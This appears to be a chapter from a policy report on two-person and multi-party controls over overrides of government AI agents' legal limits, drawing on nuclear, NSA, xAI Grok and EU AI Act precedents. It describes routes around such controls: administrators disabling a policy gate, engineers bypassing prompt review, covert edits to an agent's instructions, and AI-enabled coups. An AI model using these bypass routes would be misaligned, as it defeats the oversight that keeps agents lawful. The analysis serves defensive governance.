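Suppose the network-defence agency adopts the two-person rule for overrides. The head of network defence wants to approve the break-in to the private company's server, and the agency's lawyer is the second person. For the rule to work, both must understand the task and be able to see what is happening, and either must be able to refuse.

The two people can easily see each other if they sit at one screen, much as the missile officers share a room. But they also have to stay attentive, and a rule requiring two people may leave only one awake, as shown by Blair's crews, who slept on duty.

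The agent's actions are harder to see, because approving the override takes seconds but the agent may then work on the company's server for two hours. The Air Force requires a team to keep enforcing the two-person rule until authorized people relieve the team or it has secured the weapon. An equivalent rule for agents would require both officials to watch until the override ends and allow either one to stop the agent alone. The agent can issue commands faster than the officials can read them, so a stop button would work best if the agent also had to pause before any step it could not reverse, such as deleting files.

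The Air Force lets people deviate from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens someone's safety or a weapon's security. An agency should be wary of copying this exception, because almost every request for an override will describe an emergency, and the exception could end up covering most of them. Keeping a trained substitute on duty for when the lawyer is unreachable would be safer than letting the head approve the break-in alone.

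The lawyer's freedom to refuse depends partly on who employs the lawyer. Military personnel who ignore their duty to stop a wrong act on a nuclear weapon commit an offence under military law, so a junior officer has a legal reason to oppose a senior one. The lawyer needs similar backing, and the head should have no say over the lawyer's pay or promotion. The lawyer should also be free to turn down a genuine request because the reason for it is poor, which missile officers mostly cannot do.

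A refusal must also have some effect. Suppose the agency lets any two of five officials approve an override, so that someone is always available. The head then needs only one of the other four to agree, even if the other three refuse. The agency has less need than a missile force to make every genuine order succeed, so it could require the head to show each refusal and its reasons to the next official. A determined head could still find a compliant colleague, but that colleague could not later claim to have been unaware of the earlier refusals.

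The two-person rule assumes that both people are competent, and this is its weakest assumption when an AI agent performs the task. Missile officers train for two or three months at a central school and usually another month or two at their base before they serve on a crew, according to *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016). Training can also cover almost all of their task. The codes either match or don't, and a deputy who knows the checklist can see when the commander reaches for a key too early.

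The lawyer has no such checklist. The request is for the agent to enter one server and disable one program. The lawyer can check the legal argument, but may not know that the program also runs the company's payroll, or that the password the agent plans to use opens a dozen other machines. The head may not know either. An AI agent chooses many of its steps as it works, depending on what it finds, so there may be no complete plan to inspect beforehand.

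Replacing the lawyer with a second engineer would help with the technical questions but sacrifice legal expertise. The officials could also ask the agent to explain what it intends to do. But if both rely on the agent's account of the attack, a single error in it could mislead them both. An intruder who planted false evidence would have to fool only the agent to obtain two honest approvals. At least one official should check the evidence against records that the agent did not produce and cannot alter.

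A stricter approach would have the agent submit an exact list of commands and the policy gate block everything else. The second person's job would then be closer to a missile officer's, because an expert could study the list before approving it and any departure from it would be obvious. But the agent would be much less able to adapt. If the intruder renamed the program while the officials were reading the list, the agent would have to submit a new one.

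Someone competent enough to approve an override may also know how to bypass the policy gate. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars people with access to certain secrets about how to set off a weapon without authorization, including ways to bypass its safeguards, from any two-person team that might give them access to a weapon. By the same reasoning, an engineer who knows how to get around the gate should not approve overrides. Nuclear forces can separate these roles fairly easily, since a missile officer can spot a wrong key turn without knowing how to defeat a warhead's lock. At a small agency, the few engineers who can predict what its agent would do on the company's server may be the same ones who built the gate.

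## Two-person control of computer systems and AI models

The engineers who build a policy gate usually also administer the computers it runs on. System administrators can create accounts, change files and stop programs, and they can often edit the logs of their own actions. An administrator may be able to get around a two-person rule just by creating a second account and approving the request from it, whereas a missile officer who wanted to launch alone would have to be at two consoles 12 feet apart at the same time.

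Organizations usually apply the two-person rule to software at two points. A colleague has to approve a person's request to open a protected system, and the permission expires after a set time. A colleague also has to read and approve an engineer's change to a program, a step called code review, and a server won't install the change without a record of that approval. The colleague may be in another city and may see only a short description, so this is often closer to a second signature than to the nuclear rule.

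A server can require a second person's approval every time, whereas guards can get tired or make exceptions for friends. But whoever administers the server may be able to turn this requirement off. Organizations also often keep an emergency account that skips the approval, so that engineers can repair a broken system at night. Because this account overrides the two-person rule, a thief would look for it first.

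### The NSA after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists secret documents about the agency's surveillance programs. That June the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a congressional committee that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators, according to The Washington Times (2013). Within a week he announced a "two-man rule" for them.

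The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, quotes a later account of what Alexander intended. An administrator could open or move key information only with another administrator present, and only a team of two could enter the locked server rooms. This is very close to the nuclear rule. Alexander warned that extending the practice across the agency would take time because it had some 15,000 sites to fix.

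Techdirt, in *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013), objected that the agency was making its surveillance harder to expose instead of doing less of it. The objection also matters for overrides. If copying a file takes two people, an official who discovers an illegal override can't take the evidence to an inspector without a colleague's help. An agency could avoid this by requiring two people to lift a limit but letting any one official report the override, through a channel the others can't see.

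The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General later audited the agency's reforms at Congress's request. The National Security Archive publishes the resulting report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016, DODIG-2016-129), with many passages blacked out. According to the auditors, an NSA contractor in Hawaii took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The NSA responded with 40 security measures and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of them.

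The auditors examined seven measures they considered especially important, most of them about administrators and other users with special access. They concluded that the NSA had carried out two effectively, two partly and three ineffectively. It had only partly carried out two-person access to data centers and machine rooms. Staff followed consistent procedures for deciding who could enter, but the auditors found unlocked server racks inside the rooms at three of the four sites they visited, and the NSA had no guidance on managing keys. Even if two people entered correctly, either could then reach a server while the other was busy elsewhere in the room.

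Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many users had special access. Officials said they had relied on a spreadsheet kept by hand, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. The agency withdrew access from many users and made them reapply, and the total then rose steadily. It had also set out to reduce the number of staff who could move data on removable devices such as USB drives. The old list of those staff had become corrupted in the months before the leak, and after the agency compiled a new one, their number rose too.

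A government that wanted two-person control of AI overrides would face the same problem. If an agency has two official approvers but 40 administrators who can each switch off the policy gate, any one of those administrators can bypass the approvers. The agency would need an accurate list of them before its two-person rule could offer much protection.

NSA officials told the auditors that they had been more concerned with acting than with assessing particular risks and planning for them. The agency replied that the leak had made speed essential, and called its progress "a good news story". It also argued that no single measure could stop every insider, so it relied on several layers. The auditors accepted that the risk could not be eliminated but found that the NSA had reported some measures as complete when they were only partly complete.

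The audit is good evidence that a capable and strongly motivated agency can fail to fully implement a two-person rule in three years. It gives little indication of how common the failures were, because the auditors did not choose their four sites as a statistical sample and most of the numbers are redacted. A later audit, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), is almost entirely redacted. Its legible headings show only that the NSA had more to do on four measures in a successor program.

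The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021 describes a tool that automatically selects which collection sites should look for a given target. The NSA had too few people to perform two-person checks of the tool's rules consistently. The inspectors concluded that this and other weaknesses made the agency more likely to inadvertently direct collection at places where its legal authorities forbade it. The office's next semiannual report, which runs to March 2022, lists two-person access to data centers and equipment rooms among the controls that inspection teams still found "not properly implemented", almost nine years after Alexander announced the rule.

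The targeting tool is the closer parallel to an AI agent, since a wrong setting could lead software to do something illegal without anyone intending it. The second check failed there because the agency was short of staff. The tool would be safer if it refused to run any rule that a second person had not checked, because the shortage would then cause delays that managers would notice. Without that block, a short-staffed agency might be tempted to have an AI system do the second check, or to let the first person's approval stand until someone is free.

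### The unauthorized changes to Grok

Snowden copied information, but someone who wants to misuse an AI agent may only need to change its instructions. Most AI chatbots have a system prompt, written instructions that the developer places before each conversation. Editing it is much easier than retraining the model, and one edit can affect every user. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice attributed controversial behavior by its chatbot Grok to prompt changes made without proper approval.

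The first became public in February, when users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, believing it would help. xAI reversed it after users complained. According to VentureBeat, a former xAI engineer then asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review. The answer is unclear, because eWeek reports that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed the change. If so, xAI had some form of review, but it failed to stop a one-sentence change that outsiders quickly spotted.

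The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to an xAI statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, including in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone, whom it did not identify, had instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies. The company already had a review process for changes to the prompt, but it acknowledged in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) that someone had circumvented it.

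xAI announced three remedies, which IT-Online sets out. It would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Only the added checks amount to two-person control, since the other two remedies detect a change after it has taken effect. The statement did not explain what the checks were. In July, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company which ones it had actually put in place.

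These accounts come mostly from xAI, which had an interest in presenting each episode as one person's mistake. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company had given a similar explanation twice in three months. Even by xAI's account, the May change shows that a review process is not enough if an engineer can reach the live prompt by another route. The company needed something like Bellovin's one unavoidable path, which would have blocked any edit until the system recorded a second person's approval.

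Both incidents were also unusually easy to detect, because Grok answers people in public and thousands of them could see that something was wrong. If someone secretly added a line to the network-defence agent's instructions to tell it that the director had approved all entries into private servers, no crowd of users would be there to notice, and the owners of those servers might be the first to find out. The agency could reduce this risk by giving an outside inspector a read-only copy of the agent's live instructions, with an automatic alert whenever they changed. The copy would have to come from the running system, because an insider could edit the version in use and leave the official file untouched.

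### What AI developers require

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, set out the most influential scale for protecting AI models. Each of its five security levels is defined by the attackers that a developer could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations, most of which belong to states, and level 5 should stop their highest-priority operations. Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep model weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer people access, and set up programs against insider threats. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to describe how well the company should protect models with particular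 dangerous abilities.

The RAND scale measures protection against theft of the weights. This protection matters for legal limits on AI agents because a thief can train away the model's refusals. But someone can misuse an override, or edit a system prompt as happened at xAI, without stealing the weights. A developer could therefore reach a high level on the scale and still let a single engineer change its model's instructions.

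OpenAI employees need approval from more than one party to reach storage that contains model weights, according to *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). An internal program sends each request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource, and the access expires unless someone renews it. A 2023 Anthropic post on securing frontier models had recommended two-party control for every system used to develop, train or run them. Nobody would have permanent access to the most critical systems, and an employee would have to ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason.

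In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections, called ASL-3, for models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The protections include more than 100 security controls, one of which is two-party authorization for access to model weights. Anthropic's accompanying report also lists set procedures for changing the company's systems, control over the software on employees' computers, and a cap on how fast data can leave the network. Model weights are very large files, so a thief who gets past the two-party rule may still need a long time to copy them out under this cap, and the company may notice.

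The same protections include classifiers, programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful information. These are the closest these arrangements come to a policy gate. Anthropic's announcement describes two-party authorization for the weights but not for switching off a classifier. The company's change management procedures may require a second approval for that too, but "change management" can mean anything from a strict technical block to a form that someone fills in afterwards. For a law-following agent, the rule on switching off the gate would matter at least as much as the rule on copying the weights.

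Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is aimed mainly at attackers who don't work for states. The version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy from that month excludes from the standard's scope employees who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, so Anthropic did not commit to stopping them. Two-person rules are meant to restrain such insiders, and two-party authorization should still make theft harder for them. The policy separately addresses companies that host Anthropic's models in their own data centers, where some administrators don't work for Anthropic.

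Neither OpenAI's 2024 account nor Anthropic's 2025 announcement specifies whether these rules bind the chief executive. xAI's promise in May 2025 referred to "employees" and did not mention Musk. A written rule that covered executives would keep them from acting alone through their own accounts, but it would help less if they ordered employees to act for them. A chief executive who wants the weights copied or a safeguard removed can ask one engineer to request it and another to approve it. Both engineers may depend on the chief executive for their jobs, yet the logs would show a proper two-party approval.

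A government agency that rents its AI agent from one of these companies has the same problem. Even if the agency's two approvers guard the override perfectly, an engineer at the developer could change the agent's instructions or the model behind it. The agency can partly protect itself by running the policy gate on its own machines, where the developer has no access, and by having its own staff test every update before accepting it. But testing delays updates, including some that fix security holes attackers already know about.

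### Two people to confirm a face

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station camera with a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), the organization using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

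The word "separately" makes this stricter than an ordinary second signature. If a camera at the station identifies a passenger as a fugitive, two officers must each check the match. The second can't just approve the first officer's conclusion. A similar requirement might have stopped the head of network defence in the earlier example.

However, the two people do not otherwise have to be independent of each other. According to a recital, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, they may belong to the same organization, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The recital also provides that the rule should not cause unnecessary delay and that an automatic log of the two checks could be sufficient. Two officers on the same shift could satisfy the rule by looking at the same pair of photographs. If the system has displayed a match score of 99 percent, that score may incline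 both of them to accept the match.

The rule has two exceptions. It does not apply to systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates that compare travelers with their passport photographs. It also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of remote identification, so national legislatures could exempt much of what the rule would otherwise cover. An agency drafting rules for AI overrides should expect pressure for similar exemptions, since the officials with the most urgent reasons to use an override will also have the best arguments for being exempt.

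The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force a few days earlier, postponed it to 2 December 2027. There is no record yet of how the rule works in practice. Once there is, the most useful figure for designers of overrides will be how often the second person rejects a match that the first has accepted. A rate near zero could mean that the first checks are very good or that the second person has stopped looking. To find out which, an agency could occasionally insert a match it knows to be false and see whether both people catch it.

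## Requiring agreement from independent institutions

Two-person rules govern almost every step in carrying out an American nuclear order, but the president alone decides whether to give one. An agency that required two approvals for every override would still leave the decision to one person if the president could order both approvers to sign. To prevent this, at least one approval has to come from an institution that the president does not control.

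### The president's sole authority

American officials call the president's power over nuclear weapons "sole authority". Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that President Harry Truman introduced it at the end of World War II to limit what the generals could do. The July 1945 order to drop atomic bombs on Japan had gone out with the approval of the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff, and Knight-Boyle finds little sign that Truman took part in issuing it. According to Knight-Boyle, the National Security Council wrote the policy down in 1948, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024.

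The president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress to order a launch, and neither can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but few of them could recognize one. A crew in an underground launch center doesn't know why the president has ordered a strike. Knight-Boyle concludes that only the senior officers at the command center and the head of US Strategic Command would know enough to object. The Congressional Research Service expects that their legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

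The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) held a hearing in November 2017 on the president's authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, the first on the subject by either chamber's foreign relations committee since 1976. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, was asked whether a president could ignore a military lawyer's advice that a launch order was illegal. He replied that this would be a "very interesting constitutional situation".

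Senior officials have sometimes improvised a check on presidential launch orders. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Richard Nixon's behavior, told military officials to come to him or the secretary of state if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave officers a similar instruction near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle points out that nobody would have had to obey either man. Staff would likewise not have to obey an agency director who privately asked them to "check with me first" before acting on an override from above.

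### Two certificates for a first strike

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposed a formal check on nuclear first strikes that would leave the decision with the president. Betts and Waxman developed the proposal further in 2018. If the president ordered a first strike, the defense secretary would have to certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. Neither would certify that the strike was wise, so both might confirm an order that they thought was a mistake, as Singh (2018) observes in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*.

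Betts and Waxman wanted to prevent two opposite failures. The military might carry out a strike that a president ordered without consulting anyone, or officers might disobey on their own judgement, which would damage civilian control of the military even if they were right. If the attorney general refused to certify an order, officers would have a clear legal reason not to carry it out. The certificates would also help against forgery, because a hacker or rogue aide who faked the president's order would still need certificates from two more officials. In the network-defence example, the same requirement would have stopped the intruder who copied the director's signing key.

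But the certificates are not part of any code, so a crew could physically launch without them. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020) proposed a somewhat firmer arrangement in which the Pentagon's war room would send the launch order to crews only after two other high-level officials had confirmed it.

One objection is that certification takes time. Betts and Waxman exempt any response to an enemy attack, but their exemption does not cover a president who believes that an attack is about to begin. Knight-Boyle adds that officials might disagree about whether the exemption applied, and that the country could be unable to act if the second official were killed or unreachable. Designers of AI overrides could not use this exemption because, like the Air Force's emergency exception to the two-person rule, it would cover almost every request.

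Another objection is constitutional, because the president is commander in chief. Knight-Boyle doubts that courts would accept a veto by a second official, and considers it undemocratic to give one to an unelected official. Singh replies that certifying an order is different from approving it. Scholars also disagree about how far Congress can restrict a president's use of weapons it has already paid for, and courts have usually avoided such disputes. The country's first constitution let Congress direct military operations, and the drafters of the present one dropped that provision, which suggests that they meant to leave operations to the president. Other scholars argue that Congress can still set binding rules.

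The constitutional objection should be weaker for most AI overrides. Many government AI agents would do civilian work, and Congress routinely sets conditions on how civilian agencies operate. The president also has a constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, which makes it harder to claim an inherent power to exempt an agent from them.

The most damaging objection is that the president can dismiss both certifiers. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, as did the deputy, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor. Singh argues that such a check should work this way, because Nixon got what he wanted but never recovered politically. That political damage depended on the public finding out. If a president replaced an official over a secret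 override, the public might never learn the reason.

A president could also avoid the confrontation by appointing loyalists. Singh accepts this risk and looks to the Senate to examine nominees more carefully, while Knight-Boyle thinks such appointments would defeat the purpose of a second approver. They may disagree because they have different presidents in mind. Two certificates could well stop an impulsive order, but they would do much less against a president who had deliberately appointed loyal signers.

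The attorney general's certificate also fits AI overrides awkwardly, because an override is supposed to let an agent do something illegal, and an honest attorney general could not certify that the act was legal. The certificate would be useful when an agent had misread the law and was refusing a lawful order. For a real override, the attorney general would have to certify something else, such as that the emergency meets conditions the legislature set in advance.

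### British and American keys

A president can dismiss a defense secretary but not an officer of another country. Between 1958 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American-made Thor missiles at bases in eastern England under a dual-key arrangement, in which two states must each act before a weapon can be used. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

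The two officers on a Minuteman crew also turned separate keys, but they served in the same air force under the same president. With Thor, no single superior could order both officers to act. Either government could therefore prevent a launch, even one the other thought essential. British airmen could still have taken the American officer's key by force, because he worked among them on a British base.

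Britain had no such key for the American cruise missiles that arrived at Greenham Common in November 1983. American crews operated them. Opponents of the missiles and many supporters wanted a British key, but Margaret Thatcher's government relied on an understanding from the early 1950s that the two governments would jointly decide on any use of American bases in Britain in an emergency. Thatcher assured the public that nobody would fire a missile from British soil without the prime minister's agreement. Britain could have had a dual key if it had bought the missiles, but the government decided against paying for them.

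The critics were right that a promise of joint decision may bind an honest ally but can't physically stop a launch. An agency's promise to consult a court before every override is the same sort of assurance Thatcher relied on. To match Thor, the policy gate would have to stay closed until the court had signed. The argument over cost also matters, because a legislature has the most power to demand a second key before it has paid for an AI system that works without one.

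### The submarine B-59

People who argue for an extra approver often cite an episode from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The air inside the submarine was hot and foul, and its crew had lost contact with Moscow.

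The main source for the confrontation is Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on the submarine, who described it decades later. Orlov recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, and decided to surface. Orlov did not describe the vote in the popular version, in which all three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, and Savitsky and the political officer wanted to fire but Arkhipov refused.

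Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came later, after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns nearby. Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky had ever come so close to firing the torpedo. They disagreed about whether a captain could use it without permission from Moscow, and therefore whether any rule gave Arkhipov a veto.

The episode is poor evidence for a three-key rule, since the rule may not have existed, but it suggests that a calm colleague with enough standing can influence a commander under extreme stress. Arkhipov had that standing because of his position in the brigade. He was on B-59 partly by chance, since the other submarines in the group had no chief of staff aboard. An agency should make sure that such a person is on duty.

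### Proposals for AI systems

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) proposes restoring a similar human check over military AI. It warns that a head of state could replace soldiers with AI systems that obey one person. One proposed remedy keeps the ordinary chain of command and puts each junior officer in charge of a few autonomous weapons, so that a general would still need many people to cooperate. Another lets a large group of weapons act together, but only on orders approved by several high-ranking officials. Larger changes in objectives could require more approvals, and a court could be allowed to veto unlawful orders.

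A judicial veto is weaker than a requirement for judicial approval, because under a veto the order still goes ahead if the judge is asleep or has not heard about it. A commander whose troops are under fire may need the veto rule, while an agency that wants to break into a private company's server can usually wait for approval.

Davidson and colleagues also discuss models without guardrails, which have no training or monitoring to stop them from helping with harmful requests. Developers may use such models in research. The report suggests access should require permission from several parties or go through a system that logs and monitors every use, and that these controls should hold even against a company's most senior executives. Better still, developers could avoid making such models, or train one for a particular test and then delete it. But researchers who routinely retrain models could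 produce one themselves, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this problem needs more work.

Davidson and colleagues come closest to proposing an override when they discuss AI systems that do AI research. Some of this research, such as training a model to hide its true loyalties to test whether auditors can find them, is useful for safety but could also serve a plot. They suggest that an AI system might refuse such work unless several people explicitly sign off on it, with more signatures for projects that use more computing power. As with an override, the system refuses by default and several people can lift the refusal for one task. But here the work is legal, and the signers might all have the same employer.

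They also warn against giving a committee the final word on what the law means, because AI systems that deferred to it completely would allow the committee to stage a coup. Keyholders could pose the same danger, since five people who can jointly suspend any law for every government agent have more power than most conspirators could gather. This is another reason to limit each override to a particular agent and task, and to give the keyholders no power to widen those limits.

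*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published by the research organization Forethought, lists multi-party authorization among possible rules for autonomous weapons, along with geographic limits and a cap on how much autonomous force one person can command. It does not specify whose authorization a weapon should need. Forethought notes that the only specific American rule for these weapons is a Department of Defense directive, which the department could rescind at any time. It wants Congress to put stronger rules into the defense and intelligence bills that have to pass every year.

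Forethought's best evidence that refusals matter comes from South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Various commanders refused orders, which Forethought believes probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Legislators got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. The commanders had no formal veto, and some troops entered the building, so the outcome might have been different under other officers. Still, the commanders' reluctance gave legislators time to vote. AI agents that obeyed every order would not have given them that time. Law-following agents might have, but only if Yoon could not override their legal limits alone.

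### Choosing the keyholders

A good keyholder for an override must be independent of whoever wants it, be competent to judge the request, and have a legitimate claim to decide. None of the obvious candidates meets all three requirements.

| Keyholder | Independence from the executive | Competence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency using the agent | Low | High on the facts of the emergency | Enough to ask for an override, but not to grant one alone |
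| A court | High if judges have secure tenure | High on law, low on computer networks | High, if a statute gives it the task |
| The legislature | High when the president's opponents control it | Low without technical staff | High, but weaker if a few members decide in secret |
| The AI developer | Moderate; it may depend on government contracts | High on the model, low on the emergency | Low |
| An outside evaluator | Moderate; it depends on others for access | High on how the agent behaves | Low unless a statute appoints it |
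| A foreign state | High | Varies | Low for domestic law, higher for a jointly owned system |

The agency has to take part because it has the evidence. But requiring approval from more of its officials adds little independence if they all report to the same director. Cryptographers can build a lock that requires one key from each of several institutions, so three keys from the same agency would not open it.

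A court is the strongest candidate for a second key. A president can't dismiss a federal judge, and judges already decide whether the police may search a house. But if a judge could issue a warrant, the action would be legal and no override would be needed. The judge would need the key only where the law allows no warrant, and using it would then help the government break the law. A legislature that wanted courts to hold a key would therefore have to write a test for when to use it. For example, the judge might decide whether delay would cause serious and irreversible harm, and whether the override was as narrow as possible. The judge would usually hear only the government's side, so the court would also need its own technical adviser.

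Legislatures have the best claim to suspend a legal limit, since they make the laws, but they are poorly organized for emergencies. Singh worries most that giving Congress a role in nuclear decisions could lead to deadlock, with one chamber voting for a strike and the other against. A small committee could act faster, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot veto executive actions without passing a law, and giving a committee a key might be unconstitutional for a similar reason. Forethought adds that legislatures often lack access to secret government work and the capacity to oversee it.

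Congress could do more by setting the conditions for overrides, receiving notice of each one, and protecting keyholders from removal. Davidson and colleagues suggest that if a country concentrates its most advanced AI work in a single national project, removing the project's top officials could require the legislature's approval. Giving keyholders the same protection would make it harder to repeat what Nixon did in 1973.

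A foreign government is hard to pressure, but it has little claim to decide when another country's agents may break that country's laws. Asking it would also reveal the emergency. Requiring its consent makes more sense for a system that two states build together. Davidson and colleagues mention the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States shared work on the atomic bomb through a joint committee. Each also promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented to its use against Japan in July 1945, and in 1948 the Americans persuaded Britain to give up this right. By then only the United States had bombs, so Britain had little leverage to defend its veto.

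### A developer's veto: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Davidson and colleagues consider contracts between governments and AI companies an especially promising way to share power. They argue that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, so a company could use its contract to veto particularly dangerous uses. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was a hard test of this idea.

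Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to the appeals court's later opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February that the company accept a term allowing all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic estimated that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

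Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that the court had found the designation before it to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

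The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

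On 25 September 2026 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority also accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court probably would.

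The dispute differs from an override because Anthropic's restrictions applied even to uses that might be lawful. An agent that refuses only illegal acts would, on paper, satisfy a demand for "all lawful uses", so the Pentagon might object less to such an agent than it did to Anthropic's terms. But the Pentagon and the developer would still have to agree on who decides what is lawful, and a developer's key would give the developer part of that decision.

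The ruling suggests that a key held by the developer would be fragile. Davidson and colleagues were right that the government could not rewrite Anthropic's contract, but it could still drop and punish the company. A developer that had to approve overrides would have the same continuing influence over a government system that the majority treated as a danger. Anthropic kept some bargaining power because the Pentagon wanted Claude for up to six more months while it arranged replacements. Such reliance on a supplier might delay an abuse, but a president with six months to plan could find another one.

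A statute could make the key harder to bypass by requiring every developer that sells agents to the government to hold one. The government could then no longer avoid the requirement by switching companies, though it could still run a model whose weights are publicly available unless the statute covered those too. A private company would still have little claim to decide when the state may suspend a legal limit, because its executives answer to shareholders and its engineers may know only what the agency tells them about the attack.

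### Evaluators with access but no veto

Outside evaluators know the models almost as well as developers do, but don't have to sell them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't block publication. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, whose staff would work inside the company within an agreed scope. The organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

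These evaluators can investigate and publish, but they can't stop a company from releasing a model. Comparing them to bank examiners therefore overstates their power, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can legally order changes. The companies invited the evaluators, and a company that disliked their findings could end the arrangement when its agreement allowed.

Evaluators with access to an agent could help an override system even without a veto. An evaluator who had tested the network-defence agent could tell a judge how often it strayed beyond its instructions, or whether its account of an attack matched the server logs. The judge lacks the expertise to check this alone, and the agency has an interest in the answer. But an evaluator who also held a key would later have to investigate overrides that they had approved. It seems better to let evaluators advise before an override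 and inspect afterwards, with a statute guaranteeing their access.

For the network-defence agency, the most defensible arrangement is probably to give one key to a senior agency official and another to a judge on a duty roster, with an independent evaluator advising the judge. A president who wanted the same agents to attack an opponent's campaign bus could replace the official within an hour. The judge would be much harder to remove, but could stop the attack only if the agents' limits actually stayed in place without the judge's key.

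## Splitting a key: secret sharing and threshold signatures

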